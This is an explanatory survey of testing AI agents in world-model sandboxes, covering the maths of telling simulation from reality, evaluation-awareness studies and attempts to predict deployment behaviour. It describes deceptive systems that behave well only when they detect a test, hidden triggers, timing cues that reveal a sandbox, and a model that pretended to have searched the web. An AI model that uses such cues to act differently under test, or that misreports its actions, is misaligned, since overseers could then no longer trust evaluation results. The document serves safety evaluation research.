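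A tester can also choose the situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car in one drive in 1,000. With random sampling, the tester would need a million drives without an error to show that the model mishandles this situation in no more than three drives per million. If every run starts with a pedestrian stepping out, 1,000 runs without an error are enough, because they limit the error rate to 0.3 per cent of these encounters, which occur in only one drive in 1,000. The tester must know about the situation in advance and have real outcomes to compare with the model's. For pedestrians stepping out in front of cars, those outcomes have to come from staged tests with dummies or from records of accidents and near misses.

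## World models as test environments for AI agents

A developer who trusts a world model can use it to test an agent before release. Testing the agent on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out that an unreleased language model with access to real systems might leak sensitive information or make damaging changes during the test.

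### From proofs to sandboxes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three components. A world model describes how the agent's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that holds for the agent in that world model.

Some researchers argue that ordinary tests can't provide high confidence that an AI system is safe. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car may complete a million test miles without a failure, but the result stops being valid if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A deceptive system could also recognise features that only the test has, and behave well only when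 it detects them.

Rosas and colleagues start from a simpler use of the world model, sandboxing, in which the operator runs the agent in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect anything outside, and watches what it does. They trace the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment in their title to Plato's allegory of the cave and the demon that Descartes imagined in 1641, and credit the modern version to Hilary Putnam in 1981. Philosophers see the brain's inability to find out where it is as a threat to its knowledge of the world, but when the operator is testing an agent, the agent's same inability makes the test valid.

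If the world model is faithful, every policy produces the same distribution of runs in the sandbox as in the real environment. An agent that wrongly deletes a file in 2 of every 1,000 real runs will therefore do so at the same rate in the sandbox. The agent may still suspect that it is being tested. But every history is equally probable in both places, so a rational agent that starts out 30 per cent sure that it is in a test will still be 30 per cent sure at the end. It will therefore act on that suspicion equally often in both places.

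A world model can be faithful and still omit consequences the agent never observes, such as what a wrong dose does to a patient. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect that matters to the safety specification, including those the agent doesn't observe.

### How well an agent could tell the difference

Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent runs in the real environment or in the sandbox. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of a whole run x in each. The best guess after seeing x is the environment in which x is more probable, and this guess is right with probability

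½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = ¼ Σ (P(x) + Q(x) + |P(x) − Q(x)|) = (1 + d)/2

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The last step holds because P and Q each add up to 1 and the absolute differences add up to 2d. No agent can beat this limit, however intelligent it is.

For a one-step error of at most 0.1 per cent, the earlier bound on d gives:

| Steps | Upper limit on d | Upper limit on correct guesses |
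|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 54.8% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 69.7% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 81.6% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The one-step error would have to be about 5 in a million or less to guarantee that no agent could correctly guess whether it was in the world model or the real environment more than 55 per cent of the time after 20,000 steps, roughly the length of the Minecraft diamond task.

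How well an agent can guess whether it is in the model or the real environment also depends on what it does. In the memoryless model of the coin box, an agent that flips the coin after every look learns nothing about which one it is in, while an agent that looks twice between flips can guess right 87 per cent of the time after ten pairs of looks.

The same distance limits how misleading a test result can be. If an agent does harm in 0.1 per cent of sandbox runs and d is 9.5 per cent, the real rate could be as high as 9.6 per cent. The same problem arises if a verifier proves that harm has a probability of at most one in a million in the world model. For a similar guarantee to hold in real runs of 1,000 steps, the one-step error would have to be around one in a billion.

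### Rare cues and response times

An agent can have a serious fault that testing misses even when d is small. For example, an accounting agent might pay the wrong account whenever it sees one particular supplier's name, but pay every other invoice correctly. If the name appears in one real run in 10,000, and the sandbox never generates it but is otherwise perfect, then d is only 0.0001 and the agent passes every test. In a million real runs, it makes about 100 wrong payments. If somebody discovers the fault and deliberately puts the name on invoices, the agent will fail every time, and the average rate will no longer predict how often it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a hidden trigger can be cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't already know it.

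A faithful sandbox would include the name at its real frequency, but there would still be a 37 per cent chance that it never appeared in 10,000 test runs.

An average error is even less informative if the agent can actively look for differences between the world model and the real environment. For example, an agent that knows the code needs only one attempt to discover that the keypad is a dummy.

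All these limits assume that the agent perceives nothing except the listed outcomes. Suppose a real website takes 200 milliseconds on average to load a page and its simulated copy takes 250, and both times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. Even if the pages are identical, an agent that measures load times can correctly guess which site it is using 69 per cent of the time after one page and 98 per cent after 16. The proof of indistinguishability doesn't apply, because the history doesn't include load times.

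Instead of modelling the delays, the developer can remove the timing information from both environments, for example by holding every response until a fixed time has passed. This makes the agent slower after release.

### How often language models recognise a test

Researchers call a language model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. They often measure it by showing the model transcripts of tests and of real use, and asking which is which. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

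*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks where the language model acted as an agent. On the 746 newer transcripts in *EvalDetectBench*, twelve language models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that d is at least 0.53 for this mix of transcripts, so the best guess about a single transcript would be right more than 76 per cent of the time.

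Much of that gap may be unrelated to simulation quality, because many tests consist of exam questions that few real users would ask. The scores also depend on how the question is worded and on which language model wrote the real conversations. They measure what a language model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices unprompted.

Language models vary widely in how often they suspect, without being prompted, that an environment is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran eight language models through simulated cybersecurity tasks. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 per cent for the others. Language models can also make the opposite error and mistake real people for simulated ones.

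*SayDo* (2026) tests language models that control simulated robots. Their visible reasoning expressed suspicion that they were being tested in 19 per cent of hazardous single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of closed-loop ones. Counting such remarks can miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could be told apart from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six language models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

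An agent's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the agent's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful, because the episodes that looked like tests may have differed in other ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one 2026 finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

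### Does a more realistic simulation help?

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish between two causes of a language model's awareness of being tested, the environment (such as an implausible reply from a simulated computer) and the task. They built a more realistic simulation of a coding assistant and ran ordinary programming tasks in it. When they showed language models a simulated run next to a real one, the best identified the simulation 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models could still recognise tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, because those tasks were much more sensitive than ordinary work.

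A faithful world model can't prevent this second kind of recognition, because the tester chooses the task. If a situation arises in every test but in only one real run in 1,000, seeing it raises the odds that the run is a test by a factor of 1,000. The test still predicts what the agent will do in that situation, because an agent that meets the same history in a real run will be just as suspicious and will behave in the same way, unless further training has changed it. The test doesn't predict what the agent would do if it were sure that the situation was real.

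*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that uses more computation on each simulated step. The simulator writes four versions of the step, revises each twice using criticism from a copy of the language model under test, and keeps the one that the copy rates most realistic. The language model under test then compares the complete simulation with a real conversation. The table shows how often it judged the simulation more realistic; 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

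| Language model under test | Ordinary simulation | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Realism improved for all four language models, but a large gap remains. The revised simulations also drifted from the scenarios the testers had written, especially for GPT-5.5. Concerning behaviour became more common in three of the models and less common in GPT-5.5, so a simulation's realism can affect test results.

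Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid most of the simulation by cutting off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and letting the new language model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. On this measure and two others, the rates for simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

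The method is harder to apply when the reply involves using a computer, because another language model then has to simulate the computer's responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated continuations of the same coding sessions. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one in only 11.6 per cent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 per cent when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier responses, and read-only network services. Guessing would give 50 per cent, but the result doesn't prove that d is close to zero, because a better judge might detect differences that this one missed.

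Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulations predicted behaviour after release. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and real rates of various kinds of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Rare failures are easy to miss. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it.

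### Cost, people and institutions

Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the resources an accurate world model requires can severely limit how many situations a tester can try. They propose using a minimal model, which keeps only what makes a difference at the agent's interface. This works well for a robot vacuum cleaner but helps much less with an agent that can browse the web, because that agent's interface includes much of what people publish.

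Making simulations more realistic also uses budget that could be spent on other things, such as longer runs. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their revised simulations, which ran for up to 30 turns, with ordinary ones that ran for 235 turns at a similar cost. The longer simulations drew out more concerning behaviour but were less realistic. They are the better choice unless the agent tries to deceive its testers.

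A more fundamental objection is that an agent's environment includes people and institutions that will react to it. A world model can learn how people behaved before the agent existed, but not how they will change their habits, prices or contracts in response. In principle, Pr(y | h, a) can include these reactions, but nobody has recorded them yet.

Even a perfect model of how people react to one agent may fail when many copies of that agent are running. Suppose a purchasing agent buys fuel whenever the price falls below a certain level. In the sandbox, its order barely affects the price. After release, 100,000 copies see the same low price and buy at the same moment, and the price jumps. The outcome now depends on the policy all the copies share, as in Newcomb's problem, and not just on one copy's actions. A tester can simulate many copies together, but this takes more computation and requires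 a model of the whole market.

Dalrymple and colleagues handle uncertainty about the world by having the world model allow for more than is likely to happen. A verifier could prove that a car stops in time for every gap of half a second or more that another driver might leave, without predicting which gaps drivers will choose. The guarantee holds even if drivers become more aggressive, as long as the gaps they leave stay within that range. But if the range is too wide, no useful agent can pass, because a car can be safe around drivers who might do anything only by staying off the road.

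*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that such proofs are becoming more feasible for learned world models. It proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with a simplified symbolic version for the verifier, and cites work that measures the error this simplification introduces. The approach addresses the difficulty of proving anything about a large neural network, but it doesn't provide data about how people will react to something new.

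A sandbox can also have the same blind spots as the agent it tests. Wang and colleagues warn that a simulated evaluation is good evidence only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the conditions in which that system will operate. An agent evaluated in the same world model it trained in may score well by exploiting the model's errors.

Developers can learn how much people's behaviour changes by comparing pre-release predictions with what happens after release. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, using conversations from the time of GPT-5.2. They estimate that with a perfect simulation of the environment, the change in what users wrote would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5, compared with a factor of 21 for the browser habit. This result is encouraging for successive versions of a similar chatbot, but they caution that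 it is not evidence about a release that can do something fundamentally new.
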